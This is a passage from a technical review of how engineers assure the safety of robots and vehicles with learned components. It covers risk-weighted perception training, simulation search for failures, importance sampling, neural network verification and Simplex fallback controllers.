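A more serious limit is that the chance of a miss can depend on the distance to the other aircraft, but not on whether the network missed it a moment ago. Suppose a network misses a person in one picture out of ten. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person in any three consecutive pictures is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If each miss makes the next one 90 per cent likely, as might happen with a dark glove, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8.1 per cent. The workcell that tolerates two consecutive misses is then in danger 81 times as often,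 even though the miss rate is the same. Corso and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which also means the method can't be applied to perception systems that combine estimates over time.

The calculation also becomes unwieldy as the number of variables grows. The pendulum has two, and the group divided each into 41 values. A street with a dozen moving cars would have far too many combinations for such a table. The group suggests replacing the table with a learned approximation but did not try it.

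The method also does not guarantee safety. It makes dangerous errors less common in training but sets no limit on them in use. Corso and colleagues say engineers must still test and validate the resulting system.

### Simpler weights and other routes

Later researchers have pursued the same aim without calculating a full risk function. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car. They added this weighting to the training of SparseDrive, a model that plans a path from camera images. On recorded drives, the share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent, averaged over ten training runs. The standard detection score fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5 per cent, so safety improved without a gain in ordinary accuracy, as in the aircraft experiment. However, the evidence is weaker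 because this was not a closed-loop test.

Engineers can use a robot's controller to weight perception errors if the controller is differentiable, meaning that they can calculate how a small change in its input changes its output. *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026) trains a network through such a controller by comparing the robot's action with the action an expert controller would take from the true state. This in effect weights each error by how much it changes the action. The method needs no error model, but a small change in action may do more harm than a large one, and the weight does not account for what happens after the action.

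*Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) accounts for what happens after detection by putting the controller and a driving simulator into the training loop. The method scores each simulated drive for collisions, clearance, unnecessary braking and lack of progress, and the detector learns by trial and error to improve these scores. The paper reports safer driving than with the original detector. This approach avoids having to guess the error pattern, because the detector's real errors affect how the simulated car drives, but it needs a simulator and many drives.

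Engineers who cannot retrain the network can correct its output instead. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) estimate which true states could have produced each output, and have the controller act on the riskiest. In simulated driving, this prevented the safety violation in 33 of 45 scenarios where the original system had failed, and added 2.8 per cent to the completion time. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to true states outside the estimated range.

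### Scoring perception by its effect on the plan

Engineers can also use risk to compare finished networks. Philion and colleagues proposed an early measure of this kind, PKL, in 2020. It runs a learned planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measures how much the two plans differ. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) takes a related approach and estimates the risk that a perception failure poses to the vehicle's planned motion.

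Other measures need no planner. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) counts a detection as unsafe if it places the nearest surface of an object too far away by more than a set margin. Liao and colleagues' NDS-USC score is similar. It is higher when detections cover the whole object as seen from the car and do not place it too far away. Across detectors, this score correlated at 0.925 with the collision rate in closed-loop simulation, compared with 0.699 for mean average precision, a common accuracy score.

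*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) rates perception errors by the braking involved. For a missed object, the measure is the hardest braking needed to avoid it. For an object that does not exist, it is the total speed the car would lose by braking for it. One detector reported fewer non-existent cars than another (36,239 against 40,172), but its false detections lasted longer, and the total speed lost to them would have been about 50 per cent greater. Between 65 and 93 per cent of all errors fell below the thresholds for concern. However, the method does not account for lane positions, and on one dataset about 90 per cent of the missed cars it rated as critical were outside the car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend it for finding errors to examine, not for certifying safety.

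Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, tested whether better detection leads to better decisions. They ran the same detectors at low and high image resolution and fed the results to several driving controllers and planners. When the higher resolution changed a decision's score, it made the score worse in 34 to 62 per cent of cases. In one case, the sharper image revealed a bus beside the car's path, but the system misjudged the bus's position and braked hard. Many of the worse decisions were unnecessary braking rather than missed dangers. The score for a single decision was also a poor guide to safety over the rest of the drive. In 70 simulated continuations where the higher resolution affected safety, the score predicted the direction of the effect 57 per cent of the time, which could be chance.

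| Measure | What it scores | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision | Objects found and located | Labelled data | Treats near and distant objects alike |
| NDS-USC | Also whether objects seem farther away than they are | Labelled data | Ignores the planned path |
| Braking effort | Braking an error would require | Labelled data with speeds | Flags objects outside the path |
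| PKL | Change in the plan | A learned planner | Depends on that planner |
| Decision value | Change in the quality of one decision | A controller and a score for decisions | Uncertain link to the whole drive |
| Risk function | Later cost of an error | A controller, a motion model and an error model | Practical only for small problems |

Engineers can use the measures that need less computation to sort through thousands of errors, then apply the risk function or closed-loop tests only to those that look serious.

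### When the controller or the errors change

The risk function includes the controller's response to each error, so changing the controller makes the function out of date even if the network stays the same. Suppose engineers trained the pendulum network to err towards overestimating lean, which is the safer direction with a weak motor. If they then install a stronger motor and a controller that pushes harder, the same error could push the pendulum over the other way. Cong and Luong found a comparable effect in driving. Better detection affected the decisions of two driving systems in 79 pictures, and in 40 of those it helped one system and harmed the other.

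Retraining the network changes the pattern of errors, which affects the risk function because the risk from each error depends on the errors that may follow. Risk-driven training itself causes such a change. Corso and colleagues measured how often the original aircraft detector missed aircraft, used those measurements to calculate the risks, and then trained a detector with a different pattern of misses. Engineers could measure the new pattern, recalculate and train again, but the study reports only one round. Raising α does not correct for a changed error pattern, because it gives more weight only to outcomes that the error model already allows. The pendulum model limits later angle errors to 0.4 radians, so if an update introduces errors of 0.6 radians, the risk function excludes them even at the most cautious setting of α.

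Recalculating the risks takes little computation for small systems, but measuring the errors takes a lot of labelled data. For the aircraft detector, the group used 10,000 pictures with known positions, which are easy to get from a simulator but not from a factory camera. Measuring the errors is even harder when a system learns online, as in CORAL, because every human placement can change the error pattern.

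Engineers need these checks even when a new detector has a better accuracy score. When Cong and Luong replaced detectors with clearly better ones, 41 to 44 per cent of the braking decisions whose scores changed became worse. Engineers can instead work out in advance how good perception has to be. In *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023) use a simulator of the complete system to find which levels of perception performance keep it safe, and demonstrate this on aircraft collision avoidance. Engineers can then check each retrained network against these levels, but they have to work out new ones whenever the controller changes.

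## Simulation: searching for dangerous situations

The risk function works for a pendulum with two variables, but not for a workcell where the light, the belt, the arm and a person all change at once. For systems of that size, engineers run the whole system in a simulator and use a search algorithm to look for situations where it fails. Most research on robot test environments is about simulation. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers on robot testing. Of the 59 that focused on the test environment, 43 dealt with simulation and 13 with real-world tests.

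### One search, step by step

The domain features in the risk model, such as light level and walking speed, define the search space. Each combination of their values is one situation the simulator can run. Five features with ten values each give 100,000 situations. At 20 minutes per run, trying them all would take almost four years, so engineers have to choose which ones to simulate.

The event condition provides a score to guide the choice. For the sorting robot, the simulator subtracts the protective distance from the actual distance at every instant, and the smallest result in the run becomes the score. A negative score means a violation. The score guides the search better than a pass or fail result would, because a run with 5 centimetres to spare is a much better lead than one with 60, though both would pass.

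An optimiser then uses the scores to pick the next situations. A genetic algorithm, for example, starts with random situations, keeps those with the lowest scores, mixes their values and changes a few at random. In this invented example, it combines the dim light of run 2 with the fast walk of run 3:

| Run | Light | Walking speed | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 lux | 0.8 m/s | 0.55 m |
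| 2 | 150 lux | 0.8 m/s | 0.30 m |
| 3 | 600 lux | 1.6 m/s | 0.20 m |
| 4 | 150 lux | 1.6 m/s | −0.05 m |

Each run is closed-loop, so if the network overlooks a hand, the arm keeps moving and may hide the hand from the next picture.

After hundreds of runs, the engineers have a table of settings and scores. A decision tree condenses it into the few yes-or-no questions that best separate the violations from the safe runs. One such question is "Is the light below 100 lux?", which matches the finding about darkness in Adigun and colleagues' 2021 demonstration. Camilli and colleagues also suggest sensitivity analysis, which ranks the features by how strongly they affect the score.

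A tree can use only the features included in the search. The same demonstration also found danger when the belt sped up. If the belt speed varied between runs but nobody recorded it, the tree would link the resulting violations to another feature, perhaps the light, and the engineers would improve the lighting instead of fixing the problem with the belt.

### Many failures, or many kinds of failure

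An optimiser that has found one dangerous spot tends to stay near it, because the scores there are low, and can produce hundreds of versions of the same failure. Adigun, Huck and colleagues (2023) examined this problem in a collaborative robot in *Risk-driven Online Testing and Test Case Diversity Analysis for ML-enabled Critical Systems*. They searched for tests that broke the safety requirements, grouped similar failing tests into clusters, and used interpretable machine learning to describe them.

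The study's replication package contains results for four algorithms labelled ES, GA, SA and RS, which in this field usually stand for evolution strategy, genetic algorithm, simulated annealing and random search. The group ranked the algorithms by the overall diversity of their tests and concluded that choosing one by number of failures alone may be misleading. They also found that using risk measures to generate tests was effective.

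Suppose one algorithm finds 300 failures, all with a dark glove in dim light. Another finds 60, of which 40 involve the glove, 15 a fast belt and 5 a hand behind the gripper. The first algorithm finds five times as many failures, but engineers who rely on it will install lamps, see all 300 failures disappear, and put the robot into service without knowing about the hazards from the fast belt and the hand behind the gripper.

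The diversity of failures is harder to measure than their number. Two failures can have very different settings but the same cause. For instance, the network may fail to detect the glove both at 90 lux with a slow belt and at 40 lux with a fast belt. Clustering by settings may separate these failures, while clustering by what the robot did might group them together. The ranking of algorithms can therefore depend on which features the analyst uses for clustering.

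### When guidance does not help

Guided search does not always beat random choice. Lesage and Alexander (2021), in *SASSI*, tested this on a simulated cell where an arm carries metal parts between a workbench and a spot welder. They replaced the real cell's safety cage with a sensor that stops the arm when a person enters. They used situation coverage, which measures how many of the relevant situations, and combinations of them, a set of tests includes. They took the situations from an STPA, which identified three hazards, such as a collision, and two unsafe control actions, such as moving the arm while something obstructs the cell.

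The pair compared six strategies with 1,000 runs each. One chose positions for the arm and the operator at random. The others used genetic algorithms or quality-diversity search, which keeps the best example of each kind of situation instead of only the best overall. All six triggered all five hazards and unsafe actions. Random choice covered 54.82 per cent of the possible pairs of conditions, and the guided strategies 54.10 to 54.96 per cent.

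Lesage and Alexander say that their cell was too hazard-prone for a good comparison. Only one of the six strategies found a configuration in which nothing went wrong. If one situation in ten is dangerous, 1,000 random runs will find about a hundred of them, and guiding the search helps little. If one in 100,000 is dangerous, the same 1,000 runs have about a 1 per cent chance of finding any. The York result is a good reason to include random search as a baseline, but it does not show how guided search performs on a robot that is already fairly safe.

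The runs also exposed gaps in the hazard analysis. In many runs, a hazard occurred with no unsafe control action before it. The pair had expected such an action to precede every hazard and so serve as an early warning. In some of these runs, the operator collided with an arm that was standing still. The analysis had missed this because its diagram had no controller for the operator. The tests also showed that the arm could reach outside the cell and hit someone there. Random runs exposed these gaps as well as any others did.

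Huck proposes a different way to handle the large search space. An analyst first describes the cell as a simple model of events, such as "person enters" and "robot stops", which a computer can explore exhaustively. The simulator then runs only the event sequences that are potentially unsafe in the simple model. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) tested this on cells with deliberate flaws, including a delay between a person entering the safety zone and the robot stopping, and a button that let the person switch off the safeguard. In Huck's experiments, the two-level method did better overall than risk-guided search in the simulator alone, although the direct search had advantages in some cases. However, someone has to write the simple model, and the simulator never tests events that the model leaves out.

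### Can stored images replace the simulator?

Closed-loop tests are slow. Running a network on stored images and comparing its outputs with the right answers is much quicker, and would save engineers a great deal of time if the results predicted how the whole machine behaves.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) checked this for three public networks that steer a car from camera images. They generated 90 simulated scenarios with varied roads, weather and traffic, and tested each network on each scenario both ways. A network passed on stored images if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and in the closed loop if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

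| Network | Passed both | Passed on images only | Passed in closed loop only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

Tests on stored images and closed-loop tests disagreed in 45.5 per cent of scenarios for Autumn, 63.3 per cent for Chauffeur and 60.0 per cent for Komanda. Across the three networks, 83 per cent of all closed-loop tests ended in failure. Of the cases that had passed on stored images, 77 per cent still failed in the closed loop, so a pass on images gave almost no reassurance. A failure on images was much more informative, because 74 of the 76 cases that failed there also failed in the closed loop. The other two were borderline, and the car stayed within the limit only because the road was short.

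In one scenario, the steering error was below 1 degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. In the closed loop, a small error moves the car slightly, so the next image is taken from the wrong position and the errors add up. Tests on stored images don't reveal this because each image is taken from the correct position on the road, regardless of the network's previous output.

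The percentages depend on the two pass marks. Ul Haq and colleagues derived the limit of 2.5 degrees from a car that drifts one metre in 2.7 seconds at 30 kilometres per hour, and a stricter limit would have caught more failures. But the rank correlation between the two results, which does not depend on the pass marks, was also below 0.5 for all three networks. The group then looked for kinds of road or weather in which stored images could safely replace simulation. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, they had found no rule that predicted agreement with a probability above 71 per cent.

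These networks came from a 2016 competition, and both driving systems and scores have improved since. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for recent systems on recorded drives and in closed-loop simulation. The traditional score for recorded drives is the distance between the system's planned path and the path the human driver took. Across seven systems, its rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score was −0.36. A negative correlation is expected, since a smaller distance is better, but this one was not statistically significant. The system whose planned paths were closest to the human driver's had the second-worst closed-loop score. Seven systems are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the distance is clearly a poor basis for choosing between them.

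A newer score, from the NAVSIM benchmark, did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. It checks whether the system's plan for the next four seconds would make the car hit something, leave the road, come close to a collision or fail to make progress. However, the other vehicles still follow their recorded paths, so they never brake when the car cuts in front of them.

The 0.90 is good evidence that the newer score predicts good driving overall, but much weaker evidence that it predicts few crashes. SafeDrive had the best results for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping time to react, but it came third on NAVSIM and only fifth in the closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the simulator's penalties for driving too slowly. The closed-loop score therefore mixes safety with progress. Across the eight systems, it correlated at 0.83 with NAVSIM's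 measure of progress and only 0.45 with its measure of collisions, partly because all eight scored close to the maximum for avoiding collisions.

*DriveE2E* (2025) compared five systems in simulated scenes based on real traffic, with a similar result. VAD stayed closest to the recorded paths, but UniAD had the highest closed-loop success rate, 47 per cent. AD-MLP did worst both on the recordings and in the closed loop. Together with the steering experiments, this suggests using stored data to eliminate bad networks with little effort, then testing the rest in the simulator. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey published in August, likewise recommends at least one measure based on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other road users react.

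When a component is updated, a better score on stored images is more trustworthy if the same design was retrained on more data than if a new design replaced it. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo, the robotaxi company, which found that error on stored data and closed-loop failures followed a regular mathematical relationship as data and computing power grew, but only within one family of networks. Even when the design stays the same, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, stored data cannot measure how well a system recovers from its own mistakes, which is often what an update is meant to improve.

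### Why a search result is not a probability

Suppose the sorting robot works in the dark for 1 per cent of its operating time. In the dark, it breaks the distance limit in 0.2 of runs, and in the light in 0.001. Its true risk of a violation per run is

0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00299

or about 3 in 1,000. A search soon discovers that darkness is dangerous and spends 80 per cent of its runs there. The share of failures among its runs is then

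0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.1602

which is more than 50 times the true figure. The search has done its job well, but its failure rate depends mainly on where it looked. Comparing versions by this rate can also mislead. If a retrained network failed in 0.02 of dark runs and 0.003 of light ones, the rate in the same search would fall to 0.0166, a nearly tenfold improvement, while the true risk would rise slightly to 0.00317.

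Importance sampling corrects for this. Engineers deliberately run more tests in dangerous conditions, then weight each result by how common its conditions are in operation compared with the tests:

weight = share of operation ÷ share of test runs

A dark run gets a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.8 = 0.0125, and a light run gets 0.99 ÷ 0.2 = 4.95. In 10,000 runs, the expected number of failures is 1,600 in the dark and 2 in the light. After weighting, these count as 20 and 9.9. Their sum, 29.9, divided by 10,000 is again 0.00299.

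The correction removes the bias, but this particular search is still a poor way to estimate the risk. A third of the true risk comes from the light, where the estimate is based on about two failures. If four happened to occur instead, the estimate would rise to 0.00398. The table gives the standard error, the typical size of such chance variation, for different ways of dividing 10,000 runs.

| Share of runs in the dark | Uncorrected failure rate | Corrected estimate, on average | Standard error |
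|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in operation | 0.00299 | 0.00299 | 0.00055 |
| 12.5% | 0.0259 | 0.00299 | 0.00036 |
| 80%, as in the search | 0.1602 | 0.00299 | 0.00070 |

A moderate emphasis on darkness works better than ordinary random testing, and the search's heavy emphasis works worse than both. The best split depends on the failure rates, which nobody knows beforehand. *A Generalizable Physics-informed Learning Framework for Risk Probability Estimation* (2023) notes more generally that importance sampling needs good prior information about where to sample, which is hard to get for complex systems.

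The correction also requires the search to include some tests in the light. Without them, no weight can recover the failures that happen there, and the corrected estimate comes out at 0.002. The engineers must also know how likely their method was to pick each situation. They generally don't know this with a genetic algorithm, because each choice depends on the scores of earlier runs. A practical solution is to use the search to find the dangerous regions, then draw a fresh set of runs from fixed, known proportions.

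Roboticists have used this technique for some time. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (2016) biased simulations towards rare but critical events to estimate the probability that a planned movement would end in a collision. Capito et al. (2024), in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, added the requirement that a second team repeating the test should, with high probability, get the same estimate. They tested their method by estimating the risk that a simulated two-legged robot would fall over, with both conventional and learned controllers. When a component changes, engineers need this repeatability to tell whether a new estimate reflects the new version or only a new set of random runs.

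### Reading likelihood from the optimiser

In 2021, Camilli and colleagues proposed using Bayesian optimisation to get likelihoods from a search more directly. The optimiser builds a distribution of the feature values most worth trying, and the bulk of that distribution gives an interval for each feature, such as light between 20 and 120 lux. "Loosely," they write, "the larger the intervals the higher the likelihood of risks."

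The sorting robot shows why this does not work as a measure of probability. If the factory installs backup lighting that cuts darkness from 1 per cent of operating time to 0.1 per cent, the true risk drops from 0.00299 to about 0.0012. But the interval stays the same, because the network and the search space have not changed and the optimiser concentrates on the same light levels as before. If an update then makes the network much worse in one narrow band of light, the optimiser will concentrate on that band, and the interval will shrink even though the robot has become more dangerous.

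The width of the interval indicates how much of the search space deserves attention, which is useful for planning tests. It would track probability if every situation in the search space were equally common in operation, but this is true of few factories. The missing probabilities can come from Camilli and colleagues' risk model, which already attaches probability distributions to domain features such as light and speed. If engineers take these distributions from records of the real workplace, they can use them to weight the test results, as in importance sampling.

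### How closely the simulator matches the world

Even a perfectly weighted estimate describes only the simulated robot. Chur and colleagues list friction, material deformation and sensor noise among the things simulators reproduce poorly. General warnings about these gaps are more common than measurements of how much they affect a given learned component.

Ul Haq and colleagues made one such measurement before they compared stored images with closed-loop tests. They generated 100 simulated drives under conditions that also occurred in a set of real recordings, matched 92 of them to stretches of real road with nearly the same steering, and gave each network both sets of images. The average steering errors on real and simulated images differed by no more than 2.5 degrees in 95.6 per cent of the pairs for Autumn and 96.7 per cent for Komanda, but only 66.3 per cent for Chauffeur. In every pair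 outside that limit, Chauffeur did worse on the simulated images. The researchers suspect that it had adapted too closely to the textures of real photographs.

They conclude that simulated images are a reliable substitute for real ones. This is reasonable for the averages, which were all well under the limit, but the limit is generous. It equals the pass mark in their other experiment, so a network with an error of 1 degree on real images and 3 degrees on simulated ones would count as consistent, even though it would pass on the real images and fail on the simulated ones. The real recordings also contained only sunny weather, while the later closed-loop tests included rain, snow and fog. Comparing images also does not test whether the simulated car steers and brakes like a real one.

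Chauffeur's result matters most for systems that keep learning. The same simulator was a good match for two networks but was pessimistic for a third, so the gap depends on the network as well as the simulator. Retraining can change which details of an image the network relies on, so engineers who validated their simulator with an earlier network need to repeat at least part of the comparison with the new one. A pessimistic simulator wastes their time on false alarms, while an optimistic one hides the failures they are looking for, for example by making dark gloves stand out more clearly than they do on the factory floor.

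Records from the field can correct two things, the simpler of which is the estimate of how often each situation occurs. If a light sensor in the factory shows that the robot works in the dark for 3 per cent of the time rather than 1 per cent, the estimated risk rises from 0.00299 to 0.00697. The engineers only have to change the weights, without running new simulations.

Correcting the simulator itself takes more work. Engineers recreate a few recorded episodes in the simulator, with the same light, positions and speeds, and compare when the network detected the hand, how soon the arm began to brake and how far it travelled. They then adjust settings such as camera noise or braking force until the simulated episodes resemble the real ones. To check that the adjustments don't fit only those episodes, they test the simulator on others that they kept aside. Once it matches, they can start a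 new search from a recorded episode and vary it, for example by moving the hand a little closer or dimming the light.

This calibration is strongest for ordinary conditions, because most records come from them, but most of the search covers rare ones. A factory that is dark 1 per cent of the time will produce very few records of a hand near the arm in the dark. Engineers can collect more by switching off the lights in the real cell and moving a dummy hand towards the arm.

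## Proofs and verified fallbacks

A simulator tests one situation at a time, so there can always be a dangerous situation between two that tested safe, whereas a proof covers every situation in a stated range. Engineers can try to prove that a learned component behaves well, but such a proof applies only to the version they analysed. They can also surround the component with simpler parts and prove that these keep the system safe whatever the component does, and this proof can remain valid through many updates to the component.

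### Proving a property of a network

A proof about a neural network needs an input region and an output property. The input region is a set of inputs, usually defined by a range for each input variable. The output property is a condition that the network's output must meet for every input in the region. For example, a network that warns of other aircraft should not raise an alert if the other aircraft is distant and much slower (Genin, Papusha and colleagues, *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*).

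A tiny network shows how the proof works. It sets the speed of a robot arm from the gap x, in metres, between the arm and a person's hand. It has two neurons of a common type called ReLU, which outputs zero for negative values and leaves positive values unchanged:

first neuron = max(0, x)

second neuron = max(0, x − 0.4)

speed = first neuron − second neuron

Suppose the engineers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 0.5 metres per second when the gap is between 0.2 and 0.6 metres. The quickest method works out the range of each neuron separately. The first lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and the second between 0 and 0.2. The highest speed these ranges allow is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, which is over the limit. But the second neuron is at 0.2 whenever the first is at 0.6, so the speed never reaches 0.6. The bound is correct but too loose to prove the property.

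A more precise method keeps the formula for each neuron instead of only its range. The second neuron's formula depends on whether the neuron is on or off, and in this region it can be either. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, call such a neuron unstable. The verifier therefore splits the region at 0.4. Below 0.4, the second neuron is off and the speed equals x, so it is at most 0.4. Above 0.4, the speed is x − (x − 0.4), which is always 0.4. The property holds in both halves, which completes the proof. Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce about a billion.

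### What current tools can prove

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 tools performed on such problems. The best, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. One set of problems concerned ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. Three tools settled all 186 of these problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem, although some had originally taken days. The property was false in 47 of the 186.

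α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network in the contest, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, so size is not the only obstacle. The input regions for images are usually tiny. In a set of problems about indoor robots, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The tools can fail even on small changes. One classifier, trained with a method meant to make proofs easier, was right on 83.5 per cent of its test pictures, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0 per cent that the answer would stay right under slight changes to the pixels.

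Verifiers also have bugs. The organisers marked 94 answers from a tool called NeuralSAT, and one from α,β-CROWN, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Engineers who depend on a proof would benefit from running a second tool, which is becoming easier to get. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI programming assistant, and the organisers found no wrong answers from it. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

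For now, direct proofs are most useful for networks with a few well-defined inputs. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes an analysis of a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The verifier showed that the aircraft always turned away, as intended, from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But it also showed that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Cofer considers vision networks the hardest to verify because they are large and their requirements are difficult to state.

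Like a test on stored images, a proof about the network alone can miss errors that build up as the machine moves. Some tools therefore calculate every path the whole system could take. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares such tools on 12 small systems. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car travelling at about 30 metres per second behind another that suddenly brakes. The cars start between 79 and 100 metres apart. The tool CORA took 3.2 seconds to prove that, from every permitted starting position, the rear car keeps its safe distance for the next five seconds. However, the network receives the distance as a number, so the proof does not cover a camera that measures it wrongly.

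CORA could neither prove nor refute a property of a spacecraft docking problem because its estimate of the possible paths grew too wide. The simulated runs still looked stable. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence of danger, unless the tool also produces a counterexample.

### Carrying a proof over to the next version

Suppose retraining changes the 0.4 in the two-neuron network to 0.45. The highest speed becomes 0.45, so the property still holds, but the old proof does not cover the new weights. The verifier must run again, though it can save time by starting with the split that worked before. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), the tool IVAN reuses successful splits across related networks, and FANC transfers bounds between approximate versions of a network. If the verifier checks every case against the new weights, a badly chosen split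 can slow verification but cannot make a false property look proved.

Engineers can also prove a property for a whole range of weights in advance. In the example, the speed limit still holds if retraining changes the 0.4 weight to anything between 0.35 and 0.48, because the highest speed equals that weight. Updates within the range need no new proof, and ordinary software could reject any that leave it, which makes this approach attractive for online learning. The latest version of NNV, another tool in the 2026 contest, can analyse changes to weights. Such analysis is difficult in practice because a real update may change millions of weights at once, and small uncertainties tend to grow from layer to layer.

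Das and colleagues studied how much work a verifier can save by storing partial proofs, which they call templates. A template is a set of values at a middle layer for which the verifier has already proved the output property. If a new problem leads only to values inside this set, the verifier can stop there. If a template after the third of seven layers covers half the problems, the verifier skips four sevenths of the work on those problems, saving 29 per cent overall before overheads.

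The study found that the benefit varies widely with the network and its training. When different inputs make different neurons unstable, a template broad enough to cover them is usually too loose to prove anything. The study's method, which selects where and when to use templates, was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier way of using them. The tests reused proofs across different problems on the same network, not after retraining. By the same logic, a template would remain valid after an update that changed only the layers before it, but not after one that changed the layers following it.

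How engineers train the new version can matter more than what they reuse. In one problem that Sasaki and colleagues describe, two networks of the same size steer a robot around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the network with ordinary training, but 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained to cope with uncertain inputs.

### A fallback for any controller

Engineers can avoid most of this work by not relying on the learned controller for safety. The best-known such design is Simplex, which Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues on upgrading control systems safely while they run. The learned controller controls the system during normal operation. A monitor repeatedly checks the system's state, and a switching rule hands control to a fallback before the situation becomes too dangerous for the fallback to handle. The fallback is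 a simpler controller that engineers can verify with established methods.

Suppose a driverless cart on a factory road approaches a parked lorry at 10 metres per second. The fallback decelerates the cart at 5 metres per second squared or more. The monitor checks the distance ten times a second and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act, so up to 0.3 seconds can pass between a check that finds enough room and the start of braking. In that time the motor could accelerate the cart at up to 2 metres per second squared. The measured speed may be 0.2 metres per second too low, and the measured distance 1 metre too long.

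The cart must switch to the fallback when the measured distance falls to

D = e + (v + d)T + ½aT² + (v + d + aT)² ÷ 2b

Here v is the measured speed, d the speed error, e the distance error, T the delay, a the greatest acceleration and b the weakest braking. The table adds these allowances one by one.

| What the rule allows for | Switching distance |
|---|---|
| Braking alone | 10.0 m |
| Also the 0.3 s delay, at constant speed | 13.0 m |
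| Also acceleration during the delay | 14.3 m |
| Also the error in measured speed | 14.8 m |
| Also the error in measured distance | 15.8 m |

A rule that considered only the braking distance would switch 5.8 metres too late in the worst case.

The proof then goes from one check to the next. If the cart has more than the switching distance left, it can still stop at the next check, even if the learned controller accelerates as hard as it can until then. Otherwise, the fallback takes over and stops the cart in time. A cart that starts with enough room to stop therefore always has enough. The only property of the learned controller that the proof uses is its greatest possible acceleration, so the proof still holds if engineers retrain the controller, replace it or let it learn online.

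Shielding applies the same idea to single commands. A shield checks each command before the machine carries it out and replaces an unsafe one with a safe one, often the closest available. If the learned controller commands acceleration too close to the lorry, the shield might reduce the acceleration but leave the steering unchanged. This interferes less than a full switch, but it requires determining which commands are safe in every state, which is harder than determining when to brake. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) includes both mechanisms in its research agenda, with a verified safe controller as backup.

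### What the proof still assumes

The cart's proof holds only if the numbers in it are correct. If an update also lets the motor accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the switching distance rises to 16.5 metres. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the cart at only 4 metres per second squared, it rises to 18.7 metres, and a cart that still switched at 15.8 metres could hit the lorry at almost 5 metres per second. The formula also applies only to stationary obstacles, so if a person is walking towards the cart at 1.6 metres per second, the cart needs another 3.9 metres.

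The fallback must also be safe from the point where it takes over. If the cart is on a bend, braking in a straight line could take it into a wall. The monitor must be correct and run on time. If another program delays it by half a second, the cart travels at least 5 metres that the formula does not account for.

The proof becomes much weaker if the monitor relies on learned perception. Suppose the cart measures distance with a camera and a neural network. If the network fails to detect the lorry, the monitor gets no warning, and allowing for a 1-metre error doesn't help. Updating the network can therefore invalidate the proof, just as changing the sorting robot's hand detector changes its emergency brake. The most direct remedy is a separate sensor, such as a laser scanner, whose errors engineers can bound without knowing what the network has learned.

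Where no such sensor exists, Zheng and colleagues propose a contract for the perception component. It records the conditions in which the component should work, how large its errors may be, and when it must report that it cannot give a reliable answer. The monitor can then slow the cart whenever those conditions do not hold. Some of these error limits are statistical and allow exceptions. If the distance error stays below 1 metre in 99.9 per cent of readings, a monitor that takes ten readings a second still receives about 36 an hour with errors of 1 metre or more. The proof does not cover what happens after those readings.

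### The taxiing aircraft

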